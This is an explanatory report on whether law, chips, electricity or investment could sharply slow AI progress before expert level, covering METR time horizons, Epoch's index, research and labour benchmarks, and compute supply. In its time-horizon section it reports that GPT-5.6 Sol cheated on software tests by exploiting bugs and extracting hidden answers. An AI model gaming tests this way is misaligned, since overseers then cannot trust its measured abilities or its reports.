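# Would regulation or technical limits slow AI before it reaches expert level?

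## What would count as a sharp slowdown, and what could cause one?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models that write text, program computers and solve mathematical problems have improved quickly since 2023, and their developers expect further gains. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, aims to have a model that can advance AI research by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But progress could slow sharply before AI systems match human experts. Governments could ban or limit the work that improves models. Chips, electricity or training data could run short, or training methods could stop producing gains. To judge whether law or technology is more likely to cause a slowdown, one first has to decide how to measure progress, what "expert level" means and how to tell one cause from another.

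### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they have a neural network, a program governed by billions of adjustable numbers, predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of writing and code. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. The resulting model has learned a lot, but it continues text rather than doing what a user asks.

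The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the developer sets the model tasks, scores its attempts, and adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This works well in coding and mathematics, where software can check the result. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes in a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

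The finished model then uses computing power every time it runs. More computing power tends to improve its answers to hard problems, because it can write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning first. OpenAI released the first of these "reasoning models", o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. At about that time, progress became two to three times as fast on three of the four measures in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI cannot say whether heavier reinforcement learning or heavier use of computing power at run time caused the change, because both arrived within the same few months.

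### Inputs to progress, and effective compute

AI progress depends mainly on compute, algorithms and research labour. Compute is the computing power developers use to train, test and run AI systems, measured in operations (FLOP) or chip-hours. Algorithms are the methods for training and running a model. Research labour, which now includes AI agents as well as people, finds better algorithms. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also counts data as an input, and data, like chips, can run short.

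Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less compute to reach a given capability. Researchers often combine algorithmic efficiency and physical compute in one quantity called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date.

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later, its researchers can match that model's capability with 50 units, so efficiency has doubled. If the company uses 300 units to train its next model, that model has 300 × 2 = 600 units of effective compute, six times as much as the first. If a law had frozen physical compute at 100 units, effective compute would still have doubled to 200. A limit on chips therefore slows growth in effective compute without stopping it, unless it also leaves researchers too little compute for the experiments they use to find better methods.

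### Two yardsticks of pace

**The time horizon.** METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks and records how long they need. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a falling curve, which one can write as

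p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works, which is usually several times less than the human time.

GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, GPT-5 about three hours in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). This growth is usually summarized as a doubling every four months, but the recent estimates are very rough. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, a range in which METR calls its measurements unreliable, because only five of the suite's 228 tasks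 were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had exploited bugs or extracted hidden answers. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in these ways at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

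METR has since revised the test, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its staff published the new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, while judgment lags behind coding.

The deeper weakness is the kind of task, which longer tasks do not fix. METR's older suite consists of self-contained problems that software can score, and the human testers lacked an employee's background knowledge. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do a professional's day of work. Witkin also objects, in *Against the METR graph*, that the human sample is small and unrepresentative. Naam's comparison with real work, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more informative because it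 uses companies' own records. At OpenAI, agents succeeded in October 2026 at an estimated 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That puts the task length at which agents succeed half the time at a few hours, well below the benchmark results from the spring.

**The Epoch Capabilities Index.** This index "combines many benchmarks into a single capability scale" (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). Because many AI models have taken several of the same tests, a statistical model can estimate each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. A high score on a hard test counts for more than the same score on an easy one. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. No point on the scale represents a human expert. Globaia notes on its chart of the data that only the distance between two models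 is meaningful, and that earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch refits the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a recent change of method meant to better estimate the uncertainty.

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models without reasoning. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. That is above the September trend line, which predicts 168 for that date, with a 90% interval from about 164 to 174. Zvi adds in *AI #195*, a weekly newsletter, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has matched Claude Fable 5.2.

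The index has the same bias as the time horizon. Epoch found its clearest accelerations in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Only one of the four measures showed no acceleration. It tests models on unusual machine-learning problems with five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has proposed a different measure of pace, the perplexity of its pretrained models (roughly, how badly they predict text).

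### The threshold for a sharp slowdown

A sharp slowdown here means that the pace of capability growth falls by at least half for a year or more. The threshold was chosen for this reference and is not an established standard. In such a slowdown, the time horizon would take at least eight months to double instead of four, and the index would rise by at most 7 points a year instead of 14. The table projects growth from the November 2026 record at three different paces.

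| Pace | Nov 2026 | Nov 2027 | Nov 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year (trend since September 2024) | 174 | 188 | 202 |
| 7 points a year (threshold) | 174 | 181 | 188 |
| 6 points a year (trend before reasoning models) | 174 | 180 | 186 |

A return to the pace of 2023 and early 2024 would count as a sharp slowdown. People did not experience that period as stagnation, and progress at that pace would be far from a halt.

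Spotting a sharp slowdown is difficult for two reasons. After six months at half pace, the shortfall is only 3.5 points, which is within the scatter Epoch expects of any single record model. The latest record also stands about six points above the September trend line, so even a full year at half pace would leave the frontier roughly where that line predicted. The slope across several record models is therefore a safer guide than the gap between two of them.

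Slowdowns here are measured against the 14-point trend, so that a return to normal after a period of faster progress doesn't count as a sharp slowdown. After an 11-week study of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), on Anthropic's own version of the index. If Anthropic fell back to its earlier rate, its pace would drop by nearly half.

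### What "expert level" means

In this report, expert level means performing as well as skilled human professionals on whole tasks, not only on test questions. Forecasters use more specific milestones, which differ widely.

The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI timelines, uses two milestones that recur in the debate on regulation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, defines a superhuman AI researcher as an AI that matches top humans at AI research and fully automates it, and a top-expert-dominating AI as one that can automate nearly all white-collar work. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* defines the second milestone more strongly, as an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

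Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term. The Indian Express describes it as a hypothetical level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks. A forecaster could set a much stricter standard, such as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to beat less skilled people than under the AI Futures Project's standard, but the breadth requirement would be stricter, because falling short in a single occupation would disqualify it.

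A system could qualify as a superhuman AI researcher while falling short of the broader milestones. Growth might then slow sharply after AI has taken over AI research but before it can replace most office workers. Two people who agreed on the facts could still disagree about whether that slowdown came "before expert level", because they define the term differently. These differing definitions are also one reason forecasts of arrival dates vary so much.

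### Sorting the causes

Binding policy means laws and orders that companies are legally required to follow. An AI Futures Project proposal would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers, leaving less for building stronger models.

Technical limits include physical shortages and methods that yield diminishing returns. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, expected diminishing returns to slow the pace of progress in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute and could no longer grow as fast as it had from a small base.

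Loss of investment is a separate cause because it could slow AI even if chips were available and methods still worked. A fall in share prices would cause a slowdown only if it led companies to cut their budgets for chips, staff or training.

A company can drop a voluntary restraint whenever it likes, unlike one required by law. Lifland recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports a law that would bar a significantly stronger model from helping to develop its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, and that he has committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day version voluntarily.

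A slowdown is due to policy if it would not have happened without the rule. This is hard to judge when a data centre cannot get a grid connection. If the operator refuses because the local grid has no spare power, the cause is technical, since lifting the refusal would not produce any electricity. If the power is there and a planning authority blocks the connection, the cause is policy, even if the authority never had AI in mind. Often both contribute. If new lines would take three years to build under any rules and permits add two more, three years of the delay are technical and two are due to policy.

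Even then, blocking one site does not necessarily slow AI. The company may rent chips elsewhere, and Bogaart and colleagues report that additions of new AI computing capacity are doubling every nine months. The test therefore has to be applied to the pace of frontier AI progress rather than to a single site. It also fails when two causes are each sufficient. If a law capped training compute at a level that a chip shortage would have imposed anyway, removing either one alone would not have prevented the slowdown, so the test would identify neither as a cause, even though it is fair to say that both were.

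METR's study of Anthropic shows what such a test requires in practice, although it examined a speed-up. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR ruled out faster growth in compute. It found that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of it. Outsiders cannot check that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anyone trying to explain a future slowdown will face the same problem.

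### Slower growth, later release, slower adoption

A slowdown here means slower growth in the capabilities of the best models that exist, released or not. The public sees new models only when companies release them, which may be months after training ends. METR's study covered three unreleased Anthropic models, whose training had finished between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi points out that Anthropic's public models alone could look like a steady trend with one jump, while the internal ones show a clear acceleration. If a law delayed every release by six months, public scores would stall for a while even as the models inside the companies kept improving.

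Adoption is slower still and proceeds separately from capability. When Mythos Preview set its record in May 2026, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that such a result would not by itself persuade American companies to hand work over to AI. Their hesitation can slow the growth of capability only indirectly, if disappointing revenue leads investors to stop paying for the next round of chips.

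## How far are AI systems from expert level in research and paid work?

As of early December 2026, how far AI systems are from expert level depends heavily on the kind of work. AI models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. But experts rejected the papers that agents wrote on open questions in AI research, and the best agent tested on freelance projects matched the professional's work on about one in six. This gap gives companies a reason to hesitate before adopting AI for whole jobs. The larger it is, the more time there is for a law or chip shortage to slow AI before it reaches expert level.

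### Open questions in AI research

In most tests of AI research ability, an agent (a model that uses software tools to work through many steps on its own) tries to improve a number that a program can compute, such as the training speed of a small model. Agents have beaten human experts at some of these tasks. But researchers also have to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, and notice when an approach has failed. Some developers have tested these skills by submitting AI-written papers to conferences for blind review. Acceptance is weak evidence, since a developer can submit many papers and report only the accepted ones, and reviewers often disagree.

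*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method, called shadow evaluation. The researchers gave an agent the central question of a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but was not yet public. The original authors then graded the paper the agent wrote. The agent could not find the answer online, and the graders had already spent months on the same problem.

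The team ran two of these trials with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In one, the agent had to investigate whether researchers can break a language model's persona into traits and control each one by adjusting the model's internal numbers. In the other, it had to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate because the incoming data has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented graphics processors and full web access.

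The researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. They also surveyed the literature well enough to impress the researchers, and their opening hypotheses resembled the researchers' own first ideas. But they gave up on those ideas too soon. The persona agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours on little evidence. With 110 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist instead of starting again.

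Feedback didn't help much either. The agents consulted an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The lead researchers also disclose that some of them are known for the view that runaway self-improvement is unlikely in the near term, which could have influenced how they read the logs. Still, the scores were low enough that a somewhat more lenient grader would probably have rejected the papers too.

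The age of the models matters more. When the team reran the detector question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw most of the same failures, although this agent found a dataset with real changes, while the earlier one had relied mostly on artificial ones. The team could not test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. Developers have released stronger models since, so the result describes the summer of 2026. It is also consistent with METR's conclusion that AI is already speeding up research under human direction at Anthropic.

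### What OpenAI means by a "research intern"

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do clearly specified research under a person's direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the rejected papers, because the agents went wrong in deciding which question was worth asking and when to abandon a project. An intern with a well-defined task does not have to make those decisions.

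OpenAI reports that its researchers now delegate a great deal of work to agents. By mid-August, agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Their success rates rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. However, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, which are much shorter than the few-day tasks in the definition. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

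OpenAI both set the definition and measured whether it had met it. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. If agents failed more often in those sessions, the published success rates are too high. According to Fortune (2026), the automated AI researcher that OpenAI plans for March 2028 would set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. To do this, it would need the judgment that Kirgis and colleagues found missing.

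### Mathematics in autumn 2026

AI has advanced much further in pure mathematics, where software can check a proof line by line. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first somewhat famous problem settled by such a model, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In September the company published a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Two mathematicians working on the same problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent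 Alpöge, accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, written by a model it had not made public. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. These numbers don't give a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant and has not released the problems the model failed to solve.

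Independent checking of this batch is incomplete. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error, and it has revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs not written in Lean to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Some papers are barely readable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have binned it.

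The largest result came on 20 November, when Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part exactly 1/2. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. About six weeks earlier, OpenAI's October batch had included a weaker result, that the function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8.

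Alpöge published no conventional paper. His proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for any person to read. Lean can confirm that such a file proves the theorem stated at its top, but not that this theorem is the Riemann Hypothesis, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out. The checkers therefore used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's statement with the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, the community's library of formal mathematics, and found a match. Dozens of people also recompiled the code without finding an error, and Sutherland confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

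The case for the proof's correctness is now very strong. Checking one program with another is less circular than it sounds, because programmers have written Lean's core checker several times in different languages, and one version is unlikely to share a bug with another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib groups declared "full confidence" in the proof, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

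Mathematicians are still examining the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Institute's prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance, and in early December the institute had not decided whether a proof that relied so heavily on AI could win. James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner at Oxford, noted that no human yet fully understands the argument, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians are also checking a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If his proof is correct, it would show that a person could solve the problem without AI.

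The proof does not show that Claude could have done the whole project alone. By Alpöge's account, he began from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting and found a substitute for the one technique that does not carry over. Claude then worked out crucial steps and "far outpaced" him near the end. Alpöge chose the direction, and Claude did technical work that Alpöge, himself an expert, has yet to master. It is less clear who did what in OpenAI's October batch, where several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the questions itself.

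Forecasters did not expect this. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had put the chance of anyone, AI or human, solving another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 at 10%. Confident estimates that expert level is decades away deserve little weight, at least where software can check the answer. According to Understanding AI, it is unknown whether the same ability carries over to work without such a check.

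### Tests built from paid work

Few paid jobs produce work that can be checked automatically, as a formal proof can, so researchers usually judge AI's performance in these jobs by comparing its output with a professional's.

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or about $600 each, according to The Decoder. The projects include 3D design, architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good.

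When the index launched, the best agent scored 2.5%. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, about twice the 8.3% of Opus 4.8, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder reports 16.1% for Fable 5.) Each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent that criticised its drafts. Even so, the Center says none of the three Fable 5 deliverables it displays (a ring design, an animated advertisement and a set of floor plans) would pass as finished work. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the best rate today is probably higher.

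AI systems score far higher on GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI introduced in September 2025, than on the Remote Labor Index. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote GDPval's tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished product for each, typically a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Other experts in the same occupation compare that product with a model's, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 scored about 71%. On the Remote Labor Index, the same model matched human professionals on 2.5% of projects.

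The kind of work tested explains the wide gap between the two measures better than scoring or project length does. Both measures count wins and ties against a professional, and the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Models are good at producing text and tables, but many of the freelance projects require operating graphical software and judging the result by eye or ear, which agents still do poorly. They fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but finish coding work in minutes that would take a person hours.

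The choice of grader can also change a score substantially. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its index and tuned it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. On GPT-5.5, the judge accepted 17.9% of the projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed, which a grader would notice only by opening the 3D file. The AI judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so such judges can track progress between models, but they are a poor guide to how far models are from expert level. OpenAI also found that its automated grader for GDPval agrees with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agree with each other.

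A third test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, lies between these two. It covers 122 long professional tasks from 55 industries, all with verifiable outcomes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%, but its score is 77.4%. The score appears to give credit for partly finished work. If so, the best agents get most of the way through a typical task but finish fewer than half of all tasks correctly.

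### More code, but not as many more products

Tests also don't measure what happens to the work afterwards. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied this in software development, where AI tools have spread furthest. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 summary, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

Both numbers can be true because coding is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose it takes 36% of the effort, and design, review, testing and coordination take the other 64%. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the total effort per release falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of its original level, so the team can ship 30% more. The 36% is only an illustration, and more coding activity does not always mean faster coding. But as long as people have to do the remaining steps, those steps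 limit how much the team can ship, however good the model becomes at writing code.

Broader economic data suggest the same. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) tracks 12 aggregate indicators of an AI-driven transformation of the economy, and seven showed no evidence of one as of May 2026. These data are weak evidence about capability because they predate the autumn's models and because slow adoption would produce the same results even if the technology were ready.

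### Why success half the time is not enough

METR's headline time horizons are for 50% success, and they are much shorter at higher success rates. METR's original estimate for GPT-5 in August 2025 was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but about 25 minutes at 80%.

METR's curve, which links the chance of success p to the task length t, makes it possible to estimate the gap at other levels. Solved for t, it reads

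t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

If a model's 50% horizon h is 12 hours and β, the steepness of the curve, is set to 1 for simplicity, its 80% horizon is 12 × (0.2/0.8) = 3 hours. The table shows the horizons at other levels of reliability and how long each would take to reach 12 hours if horizons keep doubling every four months. It also shows the chance of completing ten tasks in a row at each level if failures are independent and nobody corrects them.

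| Success rate per task | Longest task | Months until that reaches 12 hours | Chance of ten successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 0 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 3 hours | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 hour 20 minutes | 13 | 35% |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 27 | 90% |

The figures in the table are illustrations. The bottom row is the least certain, because nobody has tested models on enough tasks of these lengths to measure 99% reliability. GPT-5's time horizon also fell more steeply between 50% and 80% reliability than the table assumed. Time horizons don't suit all work either, as the freelance projects show. But if the pattern roughly holds, a model that can do a day-long task half the time is still a year or two from doing it dependably, and a sharp slowdown in progress would at least double that time.

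Users can accept a less reliable model when its answers are easy to check. If software can check answers quickly and easily, a model that succeeds half the time can keep trying, and five independent attempts give it a 97% chance of at least one correct answer. This is one reason AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics.

If a report takes four hours to write and two hours to check properly, a model that succeeds half the time saves an employee no time on average. The employee spends two hours checking each report and four hours redoing half of them, for an average of four hours per report. At 80% success, the average falls to 2.8 hours. To replace the employee rather than assist them, the system has to be reliable enough that nobody needs to check each piece of work. OpenAI's agents are well short of that. In October, they still failed at about half of the research tasks that take a person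 a few hours.

### Which parts of expert level AI has reached

AI systems can prove theorems at expert level on at least some problems, and have surpassed that level by solving a few that experts had failed to solve for decades. They can also do most of the engineering in an AI research project once a person has set the question. Both abilities matter for when regulation or technical limits might slow AI, because AI companies can use them to improve their next models.

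AI systems fell short of expert level when Kirgis and colleagues tested them on open-ended AI research, and they also fell short on most of the freelance work in the Remote Labor Index. No published result shows an AI doing a whole professional job for months without someone checking its work. AI has not yet reached either of the AI Futures Project's milestones, which are a superhuman AI researcher and an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. The first is probably closer, because it covers one profession rather than nearly all of them and because AI companies are working directly towards it.

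Research judgment separates OpenAI's intern from its planned researcher, but nobody can yet measure it well in the newest models. Software cannot score it, AI judges overrate new models, and blind reviewers are inconsistent. Shadow evaluations can test it, but each one requires an unpublished paper, willing authors and days of their time. Kirgis and colleagues covered only two questions and plan to repeat the exercise with more papers and stronger models.

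## Could chips, power or money run short first?

AI systems still fall short of expert level in most paid work, and developers expect to close much of that gap by using more compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. That growth can't continue indefinitely, because each step takes far more chips, electricity and money than the one before, and better chips offset only part of the increase.

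As of early December 2026, money looks more likely than chips or electricity to run short first. Chips are scarce, but the supply is still growing quickly, and companies have secured electricity faster than analysts expected. In November, however, investors sold AI shares heavily, and borrowing costs rose sharply for some data-centre companies. Whether a shortage would slow AI much depends on how much compute researchers need to find better algorithms.

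### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), the usual starting point, examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the roughly 2 × 10^25 used for GPT-4. For each input, the paper estimated how much a single developer could obtain and how large a training run that would allow. It counted chips in H100 equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was then the industry standard.

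| Input | What one developer could use in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Time for signals to pass through the model | no supply limit | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

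The limit in the last row arises because training steps run one after another and each takes a minimum time, so only a limited number fit into a run of a few months. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would become the limit first, followed by chips.

The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed about 27 megawatts to train. The 2030 training run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But the researchers expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

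Developers are still roughly on that path. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At fivefold growth a year, the remaining 400-fold increase would take less than four years. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again found that the trends could continue to the end of the decade. It listed investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons they might not.

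### Chips and memory

Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip production in 2025, while manufacturers could make enough of the processors themselves, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging joins the two with very dense wiring. Memory now accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

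The supply of AI chips is still growing fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT set off the first rush for chips. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. There is no such lull in Google's chips. Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. By comparison, TSMC made one to two million H100s in all of 2024.

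Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) concluded in May that demand seems to be growing even faster than capacity, based on a comparison of how much text users want models to process with the capacity to process it. By then, rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. But a general shortage does not necessarily slow the leading developers, because they can outbid everyone else.

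They have been doing so. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and keep growing fourfold a year while the world total triples, their share after n years is

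share = 20% × (4/3)^n

At that rate, the two companies would hold about 41% of the world's compute after two and a half years and 84% after five. Around the end of the decade, there would be no chips left for them to take over from others, and their compute could then grow no faster than the world's. They would reach this limit sooner if Google, Meta and xAI expanded at the same rate.

Dropping from fourfold to threefold growth would slow the growth of their compute only modestly, by about a fifth when measured in powers of ten. The greater risk is that the world's stock of compute stops tripling, because that growth depends on the large technology companies raising their spending by about 70% every year.

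### Electricity

Power has not been the first limit so far. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that AI data centres in the US would have about 30 GW in 2030, and that the leading company would control 10 GW of it. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reports that the company internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, about three years ahead of the 2024 estimate. That estimate now looks cautious, although OpenAI could miss its forecast, which covers all of its work, including serving customers.

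Individual sites are growing quickly too. The record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In March 2026 the site with the most computing power was Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which has about 1.1 GW and cost about $35 billion. If the record keeps doubling at that rate, a site will reach 6 GW in 2028, the capacity needed for the 2030 training run. That site would cost about $230 billion at the $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI gives as typical.

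The difficulty is getting power to a particular place by a particular date. Large US power plants have taken two to six years to build, and the output of existing plants is usually committed to other customers. When Amazon tried to increase the power it buys from a Pennsylvania nuclear plant from 300 to 960 megawatts, two utilities objected that the deal would let Amazon avoid paying its share of grid costs. Companies therefore look for sites that already have a large grid connection. Anthropic's partner Fluidstack leased capacity at five such sites so that it would not have to wait for one developer to connect them all.

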